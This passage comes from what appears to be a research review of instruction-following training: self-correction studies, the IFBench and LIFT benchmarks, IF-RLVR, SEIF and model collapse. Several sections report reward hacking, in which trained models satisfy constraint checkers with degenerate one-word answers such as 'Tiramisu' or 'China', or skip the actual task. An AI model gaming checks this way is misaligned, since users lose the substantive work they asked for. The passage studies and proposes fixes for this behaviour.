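To find out why problems remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify Claude's failures on four of the tasks. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. Some of the percentages are based on very few failures, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The paper calls the first category "resistance", which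 may make the behaviour sound more stubborn than it was, because the category also includes cases in which a model tried to follow the feedback but couldn't do the mathematics.

The researchers tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. Making the sampling more random with each round barely helped, because the models produced more varied answers but rarely the right one. Generating 25 answers per round and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Neither confidence in the first answer, familiarity with the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps explained which errors persisted. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, only 7% were failed by all three.

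They excluded instruction following because another model would have had to judge the answers. That reason doesn't apply to hard constraints, and feedback on those can be more complete. A comment that a letter lacks the word "refund" identifies exactly what to add, whereas the maths comments had to leave out the final answer. An answer that breaks a single hard constraint should therefore be easier to fix, unless the fix breaks another constraint.

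### How much a comment adds

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran an experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that helps to separate noticing an error from repairing it. They inserted four kinds of errors into answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests. One error changed a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a comment about the error.

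| Model | Errors fixed without a comment | Errors fixed with a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Qwen3 8B left 57.3% of the errors in place without the comment and 22.1% with it, so the model could repair most of the errors it had missed. Gemini 3 Flash found most errors by itself and gained less from the comment. Some of the benefit may come from being told what to write, since a comment can give the fix as well as point out the problem. The test also used inserted errors of fact and logic, not broken constraints.

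The same study found that a model judges less reliably on requests where it can't repair the answer alone. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3 8B, only one of which fixed the error. It chose the right revision 87.7% of the time on requests where it had been able to repair the answer without a comment, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed a comment. This supports the worry about SEIF's Judger, which is a copy of the model it judges, although 72.2% is well above chance.

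### Which results really conflict

Several of these studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Guey and Bougault tested whether a model accepts a correction someone shows it, Xu and colleagues tested how it scores its own text, and Tsui tested whether it catches an error without being asked to look. A model could overrate its own text, overlook an error and still accept a correction when shown one. Likewise, Jiang and colleagues blamed most remaining failures on the model's use of feedback, whereas Madaan and colleagues blamed most of Self-Refine's failures on the feedback itself, which was wrong much more often because it came from the same model without an answer key.

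CORGI's gains also show how well a model uses feedback, because a critic identified the broken constraints for it. SCoRe trained its model to revise answers without a critic, so its success doesn't contradict the failure of models that lack such training.

Findings conflict on whether models can improve their reasoning by reviewing it without extra training. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell on all three of their benchmarks. Stav and colleagues found that all five models improved on the open-ended questions of BBEH, by between 1.4 and 11.7 points. Newer models may be better at reviewing their work, but the two studies also used different questions and prompts. Huang and colleagues also objected that the same number of calls might achieve more if used to generate independent answers, and the newer result doesn't rule this out. The SAT result, by contrast, is what Kamoi and colleagues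 predicted for tasks where checking is much easier than answering.

The most important disagreement for constraints is between the SAT and IFEval results. Both tasks have requirements that are easy to check, but models repaired about half or more of their wrong SAT answers, while Qwen3-32B repaired about one in nine faulty IFEval drafts. The SAT prompt required a check of every clause, which may explain part of the gap, but the source of the errors may matter more. A model usually fails at SAT because the search is hard, even though what each clause requires is clear. Qwen3-32B already met most of the IFEval constraints, so its remaining errors may come from misreading a constraint or miscounting, which it could easily repeat when it reviews its draft.

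One experiment could separate these explanations. Several current models would answer requests with hard constraints, and checkers would sort the drafts into good and faulty. Each model would then review its own drafts and the other models' drafts, once with a general request to look for errors and once with an instruction to check every constraint in turn. The researchers would record how often each model flagged faulty drafts and how often it flagged good ones. If the detailed instruction raised detection on a model's own drafts to the level seen in SAT, the earlier failure was mainly due to prompting. If a model still missed most faults in its own drafts but caught most of those in other models' drafts, the cause would be shared errors or a preference for its own text. Running each review with and without a label naming the draft's author would help distinguish these two causes.

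The same drafts could test the later steps. The models would accept or reject each edit in a mix of valid and harmful ones, which would show whether they accept only the valid ones. They would then revise the faulty drafts after being told exactly which constraint was broken, so any remaining failures would come from the revision itself. A control group would use the same number of calls to write new drafts and choose among them without a checker. People would have to judge whether drafts meet soft constraints, because a judge model could make the same errors that the experiment is meant to detect.

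## Do the gains carry over to new constraints, and what do they cost?

Users ask for constraints that no training set contains. A model that has practised word limits and keywords may still fail to write a letter in which each sentence is exactly two words longer than the last. Most of the gains described so far are on IFEval, which has only 25 public constraint templates, so they could reflect either a general skill or practice on those templates. The early evidence is mixed. CORGI's training in correction improved Llama 3 by only one point on new tasks, while VerIF's training on soft constraints alone also improved performance on IFEval's hard constraints.

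### IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test models on 58 constraints they weren't trained on, each with its own checker. Language model users suggested some, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. A model might have to write every third word in French, use only words whose length is a prime number, or keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

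The benchmark has 300 prompts. Except for a group of self-contained tasks, each prompt adds one or two constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The requests come from an unreleased part of WildChat, so no model could have trained on them. People checked that each request and its constraints made sense together.

In 2025, even small models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its templates better than the general skill. The gap alone can't establish this, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints. Using only words of prime length would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model trained on neither. Testing models on new constraints as easy as IFEval's would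 better separate overfitting from difficulty.

The finding that leading models score below 50% is now out of date. LLM Stats' *IFBench* leaderboard lists 76.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed the same model at 95.0% on IFEval, so a gap of 18.5 points remains. The IFBench page ranks Hermes 3 70B first with 81.2%, which is doubtful because the model dates from 2024 and the best models of 2025 scored far lower. The higher scores don't prove that models have improved on unfamiliar constraints, because IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025 and developers can now train models on them too.

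### How far IF-RLVR's gains reach

IF-RLVR, which rewards a model for passing checkers, trained on IFEval's templates and 29 new ones and held out IFBench's constraints for testing. The table shows Tülu 3 8B's percentage scores on IFBench, starting from the DPO-trained version.

| IFBench constraints | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
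| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Choice of words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

(The paper's introduction gives a rise from 28.9 to 45.9, but 28.9 is the score of the finished Tülu 3 model, which wasn't the starting point.)

A gain of 19 points is much too large to be chance, even with only 300 prompts. But some of the test constraints closely resemble ones used in training. Both training and IFBench include a template that requires a given keyword at a set position in a given sentence. One training template requires a palindrome, and an IFBench template requires at least ten. Another training template forbids repeating any word, and an IFBench template limits how often a word may be repeated. Most of IFBench's 58 constraints have no obvious counterpart in training, but a score that excludes the near matches would better show how well the gains carry over to new constraints.

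Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data and got the best IFBench scores by training on more than one constraint per prompt, although the benchmark's prompts never combine more than two.

To test variety, the researchers trained on their 29 new templates plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Accuracy on IFEval was highest with all 25, but IFBench scores depended much less on how many IFEval templates were used. The researchers recommend a larger and more varied set of constraints, but this experiment mainly supports that advice for constraints the model will be given again after training.

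Many constraints contain a number, and even for a familiar kind of constraint, the skill doesn't fully carry over to numbers outside the training range. In one run, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range that included the tested values did at least as well as the one trained on the tested range, and often better.

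In another test, the researchers removed four of IFEval's nine constraint categories from training, one at a time: length, keywords, letter case and format. Accuracy on IFEval fell most without length or keywords. It barely changed without case or format, staying at 89.65%, perhaps because practice with other constraints made up for the missing ones.

That reading is doubtful for format, because the model already met 94.2% of those constraints before IF-RLVR and had little left to learn. Letter case is better evidence, because the model rose from 82.9% to 92.0% there with full training. But these scores cover all of IFEval, so they would show only part of a drop in a single category.

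GRPO's lead of 9 to 10 points over DPO on IFEval also shrank on unfamiliar constraints. On IFBench, GRPO scored 28.6% against DPO's 25.2% when training started from the fine-tuned model, and 30.6% against 29.3% when it started from the model already trained with DPO. With 300 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so neither lead is reliable. Most of GRPO's advantage in that comparison was specific to the kinds of constraints it was trained on.

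### Reasoning and rewriting

Models that reasoned before answering did better on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues ran IF-RLVR on pretrained base models, using a prompt format that encourages reasoning, and compared them with models already trained as assistants.

| Model family | IFEval, from assistant | IFEval, from base with reasoning | IFBench, from assistant | IFBench, from base with reasoning |
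|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2 | 88.2 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1 | 87.8 | 45.9 | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 44.6 | 46.6 |

In every family, the base model ended up behind the assistant (Tülu 3 for Llama) on IFEval and ahead of it on IFBench. Reasoning could help with new constraints because the model can work out what they require instead of relying on habit. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups had different starting points and the base models could write answers up to five times as long. The base models also didn't become useful assistants. The Qwen2.5 base model scored 15.3% on GSM8K's maths problems and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general helpfulness.

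Practice at rewriting may also help, which is relevant to the claim that correction is a skill worth training. In a second version of IFBench, the model is given an answer that violates the constraint and must rewrite it to comply. After training on ordinary prompts only, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 45.9% on the ordinary version and 71.7% on the rewriting version. Rewriting is probably easier because the content already exists and the model mainly has to satisfy the constraint.

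Training on a mixture of ordinary and rewriting prompts raised the scores to 54.8% and 72.9%, while training on rewriting prompts alone lowered them to 34.7% and 68.6%. Training on rewriting thus seems to improve first answers only when the model is also trained on ordinary prompts, though the evidence comes from only one model.

### The constraint before the task

IF-RLVR made Tülu 3 worse at answering ordinary requests. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, a loss of more than a third, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests changed much less. GSM8K fell from 84.3% to 83.2% and MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, fell from 68.7% to 66.4%, while BBH, which tests reasoning, rose from 68.7% to 68.9%.

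In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears more than once. An ordinary recipe fails almost immediately because "whisk the yolks with the sugar" uses "the" twice. A careful answer might read: "Whisk yolks, sugar. Fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into cold espresso. Layer everything, dust cocoa, chill overnight."

The one-word answer "Tiramisu" also satisfies the constraint. The checker tests only for repeated words, so it gives both answers the same reward. The one-word answer is also safer, because each additional word could be a repeat. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models favour the recipe in such conflicts, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to favour the constraint.

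In a more extreme case, the prompt combined a maths problem about pricing flowers with requirements for at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model repeatedly wrote five of the required words in bold and never attempted the problem.

GPT-4.1 rated answers from before and after training as replies to the same requests with the constraints removed, and the answers from before training scored higher. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a recipe that can't repeat "the" will be worse for it. But that doesn't explain the drop on AlpacaEval, where most requests don't impose constraints of this kind, so the model seems to have learned habits that it keeps even when nobody asks for them.

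### Adding a preference reward

Pyatkin and colleagues propose adding a reward model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. If $V$ is the reward from the checkers and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if }V>0\text{ and }S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if }V>0\text{ and }S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if }V\le 0\end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 7, roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose passing a check gives a reward of 1, and the reward model scores the careful tiramisu recipe 8 and the single word 2. The recipe's final reward is then 2 and the single word's is 0.5, so training favours the recipe.

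An excellent recipe that repeats "the" still earns 0, less than the one-word answer "Tiramisu". If the model never writes a recipe that follows the constraint, training will keep pushing it towards "Tiramisu". The added reward can only help on requests where the model sometimes does the task and follows the constraint in the same response.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
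| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference reward prevented most of the damage on AlpacaEval, but the gain on IFEval was less than half as large as with checkers alone, and the gain on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, fell from 19 points to about 4.5. In these runs, there was a trade-off between following constraints and answering well. Longer training might have recovered some of the lost gains, since the combined run lasted 1,100 steps and a typical IF-RLVR run lasted 2,000.

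### LIFT: constraints on part of an answer

Another remedy is to check the task itself during training. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) does this with requests to write a document from an outline, where each constraint applies to one section. In a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and trace the event's origins.

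Checkers score the hard constraints, and a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scores the content. Both evaluate only the section that a constraint concerns. Following the outline counts for only 10% of the score, so a well-formatted document with no real content scores poorly.

The benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks. In eight of its ten groups, the tasks have an outline. The other two groups have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole answer, as in IFEval. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, including these (scores out of 100):

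| Model | With outline | Without outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 71 |

The strongest models did much worse on tasks without an outline, even though these tasks have far fewer constraints in total. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one model scored significantly lower without the outline. This is probably because a rule that covers the whole text can be broken in more places than a rule that covers one section. For example, a single lowercase word anywhere breaks a requirement to write the whole text in capitals.

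On short documents, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 71 with the fewest constraints to 47 with the most, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 97 to 93. Each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere in the document also lowered the score of an otherwise unchanged section, by about 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3.

The judge, Gemma, is too lenient for small differences in these scores to mean much. Human annotators found 78 cases in which a section broke its constraint, and Gemma accepted 45 of them. When it had to search the complete document, it accepted 68. Limiting the judge to the relevant section therefore helps, but its remaining mistakes may still inflate the highest scores in the table.

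### What LIFT's training transfers

Goldstein and colleagues also released LIFT-Train, a set of 34,258 training tasks. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B on either LIFT-Train or IFTrain, the set with Pyatkin and colleagues' 29 training constraints. Other researchers built the AdvancedIF and ComplexBench benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
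| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set greatly improved the benchmark it most resembles and did little for the others. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that only LIFT-Train improved both outside benchmarks, but each gain was less than a point and could be chance. LIFT-Train raised the LIFT-Bench score by 40 points but the IFBench score by only 0.8. Some of those 40 points may also come from learning what Gemma scores highly, since Gemma both supplied the training reward and graded the test.

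The IFTrain column changes the interpretation of the IF-RLVR result. A gain of 16 points on IFBench suggests that the model learned to handle new constraints, but the same model gained only 2.8 points when it had to write whole documents. The improvement carried over mostly to other short, mechanical constraints similar to those used in training.

LIFT-Train has a clearer advantage in answer quality. During training on IFTrain, the median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received full marks. With LIFT-Train, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer with fewer than 30 words had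 a reward of at least 0.8.

The difference could come from the document format, since an outline demands a long answer. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on only the LIFT-Train tasks without outlines, which look much like IFTrain's prompts but still reward content. Its answers didn't shrink either. This supports the idea that checking the content prevents the collapse, although the topics differed from IFTrain's.

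The gains from training on one form of LIFT task partly carried over to the other. On tasks without outlines, Qwen3-32B scored 60.4 before training, 80.5 after training only on tasks with outlines, and 89.6 after training on both forms. On tasks with outlines, it scored 69.1 before training, 79.8 after training only on tasks without outlines, and 91.9 after training on both. Both forms used the same kinds of constraints, so the model only had to apply familiar rules to a different stretch of text.

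### Label-free training and SEIF on other tasks

The same question applies to methods in which a model supplies much of its own reward. Ren and colleagues tested their two methods of this kind on AgentIF and WritingBench. AgentIF takes its instructions from 50 real applications in which models act as agents, and each instruction averages about 12 constraints and 1,700 words. WritingBench covers many kinds of writing, from creative to technical. The table shows scores out of 100 for the models that appear in both papers.

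| Model and benchmark | Before | Label-free method | SEIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AgentIF | 42.8 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AgentIF | 54.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AgentIF | 53.4 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B, AgentIF | 57.4 | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WritingBench | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WritingBench | 57 | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WritingBench | 47 | 48 | 47 |
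| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B, WritingBench | 76 | 71 | 77 |

(The label-free paper scores WritingBench out of 10 and gives one decimal place, so those rows are rounded.)

The label-free method outperforms SEIF on IFEval, but neither method is consistently ahead on these tasks, as one would expect if the IFEval lead came from the label-free method's checkers for hard constraints.

The gains on AgentIF are encouraging because its long instructions look nothing like the training prompts, but they are uneven. With the label-free method, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B's AgentIF score fell slightly, from 47.2 to 46.9. R1-0528-Qwen3 8B lost 5 points on WritingBench while gaining 7.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Ren and colleagues suggest that this model had already been trained extensively on writing and that further training interfered with it.

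SEIF's only loss on these two benchmarks was 0.1 points on WritingBench, for Llama 3.1 8B. But longer training reduced its gains on Multi-IF's multilingual conversations. Qwen2.5 7B gained 2.9 points there with three passes through the data in the first round and one in each later round, but 0.6 points with three passes in every round.

Neither method did much harm to general knowledge and reasoning. For SEIF, Ren and colleagues report scores for three models on five benchmarks. Of these 15 scores, nine rose, one stayed the same and five fell. The largest fall was for Llama 3.1 8B, from 30.3% to 28.8% on the science questions of GPQA, or three questions out of 198. All three models lost between 0.2 and 0.4 points on the AIME 2025 maths competition.

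Ren and colleagues say that general abilities mostly held up under the label-free method but that some scores declined, which they attribute to a conflict between following instructions and reasoning. The training also included 4,501 maths problems and 1,929 science questions to protect those abilities, so the result doesn't show how training on constraints alone would have affected them.

The label-free method shows no sign of having made answers collapse as IFTrain did. Qwen2.5 7B's answers to requests with constraints grew longer during training. Many of the soft constraints concern content, style or audience, and a one-word answer would fail most of them. But neither paper reports scores on AlpacaEval, the test on which IF-RLVR lost the most.

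## How much of the gain comes from the model itself?

All the methods described so far use something from outside the model, although papers on self-training usually claim that a model improved with little help from people or stronger models. The methods differ in what they use, and the table shows where each part came from in six of them.

| Method | Starting material | Constraints | Checking programs | Other judgments |
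|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks written by the researchers | GPT-3, as part of its new instructions | Simple filters from the researchers | None |
| AutoIF | 36 hand-written constraints and ShareGPT requests | The model or a stronger teacher | The model or a stronger teacher | The same model, plus a small one that compares checkers with constraints |
| IF-RLVR | Requests from Tülu 3's public data | Researchers (54 templates) | Researchers | None |
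| VerIF | Existing requests and answers | Llama 3.1 70B, plus scripts | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
| Label-free method | 3,000 existing instructions | GPT-4o | Fixed rules | A classifier trained on pseudo-labels |
| SEIF | 5,120 existing instructions | The model | None | The model |

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the label-free method's self-supervision doesn't extend to the instructions. GPT-4o wrote the constraints, which determined what the smaller model practised, but it never provided any answers.

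SEIF comes closest to having a model train itself, but people still contributed a good deal. Its starting instructions come from OpenAssistant, Super-NaturalInstructions and the Self-Instruct data. Ren and colleagues gave the Filter five worked examples, the Judger nine, and the Instructor a list of 25 soft and 24 hard constraint types to draw on.

That list matters for SEIF's main result because all 24 hard types also occur among IFEval's 25 templates, including unusual ones such as repeating the request before answering it. The Instructor could propose other types and wrote the individual constraints itself, but the researchers gave it a list that nearly matches the test. Training with a list that shares no types with IFEval would show how much the overlap helped.

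Most of Qwen2.5 7B's final IFEval score came from its developer's training in following instructions, which took place before SEIF began. Self-Instruct started from a version of GPT-3 with no such training, so it is better evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions mostly from its own text.

### Distillation and Alpaca

Self-training can easily turn into distillation, as it did with Alpaca, which Taori and colleagues released in 2023. They used the Self-Instruct procedure but trained LLaMA on data written by a different model, Text-Davinci-003. When GPT-3 improves by training on its own text, it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. LLaMA could also learn skills that OpenAI had trained into Text-Davinci-003 with human feedback, so Alpaca indirectly benefited from that feedback.

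Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their dataset with Unnatural Instructions, a similar dataset that Honovich and colleagues generated with InstructGPT-002. They describe Unnatural Instructions as distillation from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and their own method, Self-Instruct, as distillation from a model to itself.

A stronger teacher often helps, as it did when InstructGPT-003 rewrote the Self-Instruct answers and when GPT-4 replaced Qwen2 72B as the teacher in AutoIF.

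But a strong teacher doesn't guarantee a large gain. Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer a set of requests with constraints and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the answers. Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score rose only from 73.9 to 74.2, and its CFBench score fell by a point. The model had already learned the basics that LLaMA learned through Alpaca's training. Ren and colleagues also don't report checking GPT-5.1's answers against the constraints before training on them, so some of the answers may have broken the constraints.

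### Ten ways to train the same model

The fine-tuning result comes from the most direct comparison of these methods, in which Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B in ten ways. For the methods compared with SEIF, they had the untrained model add constraints to SEIF's 5,120 instructions and took the other settings from the original papers. The IFEval column gives loose per-prompt accuracy.

| Method | What the model learns from | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
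|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 73.9 | 47 | 55.1 |
| Decompose, critique, refine | Its own corrections, one constraint at a time | 73.4 | 46 | 54.8 |
| Humpback | Instructions written to fit web text | 73.7 | 47 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-5.1's answers | 74.2 | 46 | 55.7 |
| I-SHEEP | Its own answers, filtered by its own assessment | 75.8 | 49 | 56.4 |
| SEIF, Instructor not trained | Its own verdicts | 75.9 | 48 | 56.1 |
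| ProxyReward | Questions that test what an answer covers | 76.1 | 49 | 57.0 |
| SELF | Its own written feedback and better outputs | 76.2 | 47 | 56.1 |
| Self-Rewarding | Its own scores | 76.4 | 48 | 56.7 |
| Meta-Rewarding | Its own scores and its judgments of them | 76.6 | 49 | 57.6 |
| Full SEIF | Its own verdicts on increasingly hard requests | 78.6 | 51 | 59.0 |

In Ren and colleagues' own comparison, a model gains 2 to 3 points by learning from its own judgments and about as much again if it also learns to write harder requests. They report a single score for each method, with no repeated runs or error bars, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

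SEIF's 2-point lead over Meta-Rewarding amounts to about 11 of IFEval's 541 prompts. If there were 80 prompts on which only one of the two models succeeded, chance alone would typically produce a difference of √80, or about 9 prompts, between equally good methods, so the lead could easily be luck. SEIF's gain of about 25 prompts over the untrained model would be hard to explain by chance.

This estimate doesn't account for differences between training runs. The label-free paper gives some idea of their size, because it tested three of the same methods as the SEIF paper on Qwen2.5 7B. Self-Rewarding scored 75.2 on IFEval, 1.2 points lower than in the SEIF paper, and fine-tuning scored 43 on CFBench, 3 points lower. The training data probably differed too, but these differences are as large as most of the gaps between methods in the table.

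SEIF also had a tuning advantage, because its scores come from the best of six training schedules, while the rivals used their original settings. With one pass through the data in every round, SEIF led Meta-Rewarding by only 0.8 points on IFEval and scored below it on CFBench and FollowBench.

Human ratings are better evidence for SEIF than the benchmark scores are. Annotators who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred SEIF's answers in 53.5% of cases and Meta-Rewarding's in 25.5%. When they compared full SEIF with the version that has an untrained Instructor, they preferred the former in 56.5% of cases and the latter in 22.0%. The harder requests therefore probably help, although the benchmark scores alone don't establish this.

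Methods with more outside help do better on hard constraints. Ren and colleagues also report scores for three trained models built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Source of the reward | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | | 73.8 | 34 | 53.8 |
| SEIF | The model itself | 78.4 | 36 | 57.3 |
| Label-free method | Programs and a small classifier | 83.0 | 40 | 57.5 |
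| VerIF | Programs and QwQ-32B | 87.1 | 41 | 56.9 |

VerIF started from Tülu 3, another model based on Llama 3.1 8B, so its row isn't strictly comparable. Still, the IFEval scores differ by almost 9 points and the FollowBench scores by less than one, so the advantage seems mostly limited to constraints that a program can check.

### The gap between judging and writing

A model that judges its own answers can learn from them only if its verdicts contain information that its first attempts didn't use. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of model $f$'s answers, and let $f[w]$ stand for the same answers after each one receives a weight $w$ based on the model's own verdict. The generation-verification gap is

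$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f[w])-J(f)$$

In the simplest version, the model keeps the answers it approves and discards the rest. Suppose 70% of its letters to Ms Okafor include the word "refund", and it approves 74% of these letters and 26% of the others. Out of 100 letters, it keeps about 52 good ones and 8 faulty ones, so 87% of the letters it keeps are good, a gap of 17 percentage points over the original 70%. If it approves every letter because it treats "money back" as equivalent to "refund", the gap is zero.

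For a single request, with $u$ as the true score of an answer, the gap can also be written as

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

A judge can therefore make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as good answers tend to get higher weights than bad ones. If its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, collecting more of them won't help.

Training then tries to make the model's first answers as good as the ones it kept. The gain could exceed the gap between the two, because practice on some requests could improve performance on others. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, some models improved by more than the gap, but only because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format. This gain is easy to mistake for better reasoning, though it may be what a developer wants when teaching a model to follow constraints.

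The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Yi models without instruction training. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged every answer once. For the smallest models, the gap on grade-school and competition maths was zero or negative with nearly every method of asking for a verdict. When verdicts included reasoning and a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute.

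Other tasks showed that a model may not gain from selecting among its own answers even when they are easy to check. A 4×4 Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but Qwen2 7B, which solved 2.1% of the puzzles, gained nothing by selecting among its solutions. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8%, and its accuracy rose to 25.8% among the solutions it approved. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models can't carry out the check reliably even when the prompt explains it. On trivia questions, where a model either knows the fact or doesn't, the gap stayed below 1 point for every Qwen2 model they tested.

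Models also judged each other's answers. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer, whose mistakes were harder to detect. This supports VerIF's choice of a capable outside judge. It also means developers can't assume self-judgment will get easier as models improve, because the writer improves along with the judge.

Further rounds of self-training soon stopped helping. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to produce a right answer in a few attempts but less likely to produce one in many attempts. They had become more consistent but lost some rare right answers, possibly because they failed to identify those answers as right.

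SEIF's scores also levelled off after three rounds, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove the cause is the same. SEIF writes new requests in each round, and Song and colleagues didn't test constraints. They also didn't let models run programs, which would add information from outside the model. In AutoIF, a model writes code to count words and the computer runs it, so the verdict can be right even if the model would have miscounted.

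### Does training on generated data ruin a model?

A model that repeatedly learns from its own answers might accumulate mistakes until it becomes useless. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this process, known as model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and so on.

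The models got worse at predicting real text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20 to 28 when training included none of the original data. The models got only slightly worse when each new one also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

Sampling alone can cause such losses. Suppose one letter in 1,000 opens with a joke, and the next model is trained on 1,000 generated letters. The chance that none of them opens with a joke is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the simplest version of the theory, if a model is trained on no such letters, neither it nor any later model produces one. Over many rounds, other unusual openings disappear in the same way.

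Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that model collapse depends on throwing old data away. They trained small language models on children's stories for several rounds. Prediction error rose when they replaced the old data with newly generated stories each round, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier data, including the original stories. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because an equally large dataset made only of generated stories still led to worse models.

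They also proved a version of this result for linear models. If new data replace old data, the error after $n$ rounds grows in proportion to $n$. If the data accumulate, it grows no faster than

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}$$

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds, replacement gives ten times the error of the first round, while accumulation gives at most 1.55 times.

Both papers found that original data protect a model, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest. The papers also use different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if a model's error stays bounded, even if the model gets somewhat worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

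Neither experiment filtered the generated text, and filtering changes the outcome. In arithmetic tests reported in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked examples did worse than the model that generated them. Selecting examples with a checker reversed this, even when the checker wasn't very good. On a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1, the new model did better than the generator once the checker scored about 0.6.

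However, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows for linear regression that filtering with an outside verifier can improve a model at first, but repeated training eventually pulls the model towards the verifier's beliefs. If a judge accepts a letter as warm only when it has three exclamation marks, a model trained on its verdicts for long enough may come to write that way. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that even with filtering by a reward model, performance in maths rose and then fell when every round had the same data budget. Larger budgets in later rounds gave steadier gains.

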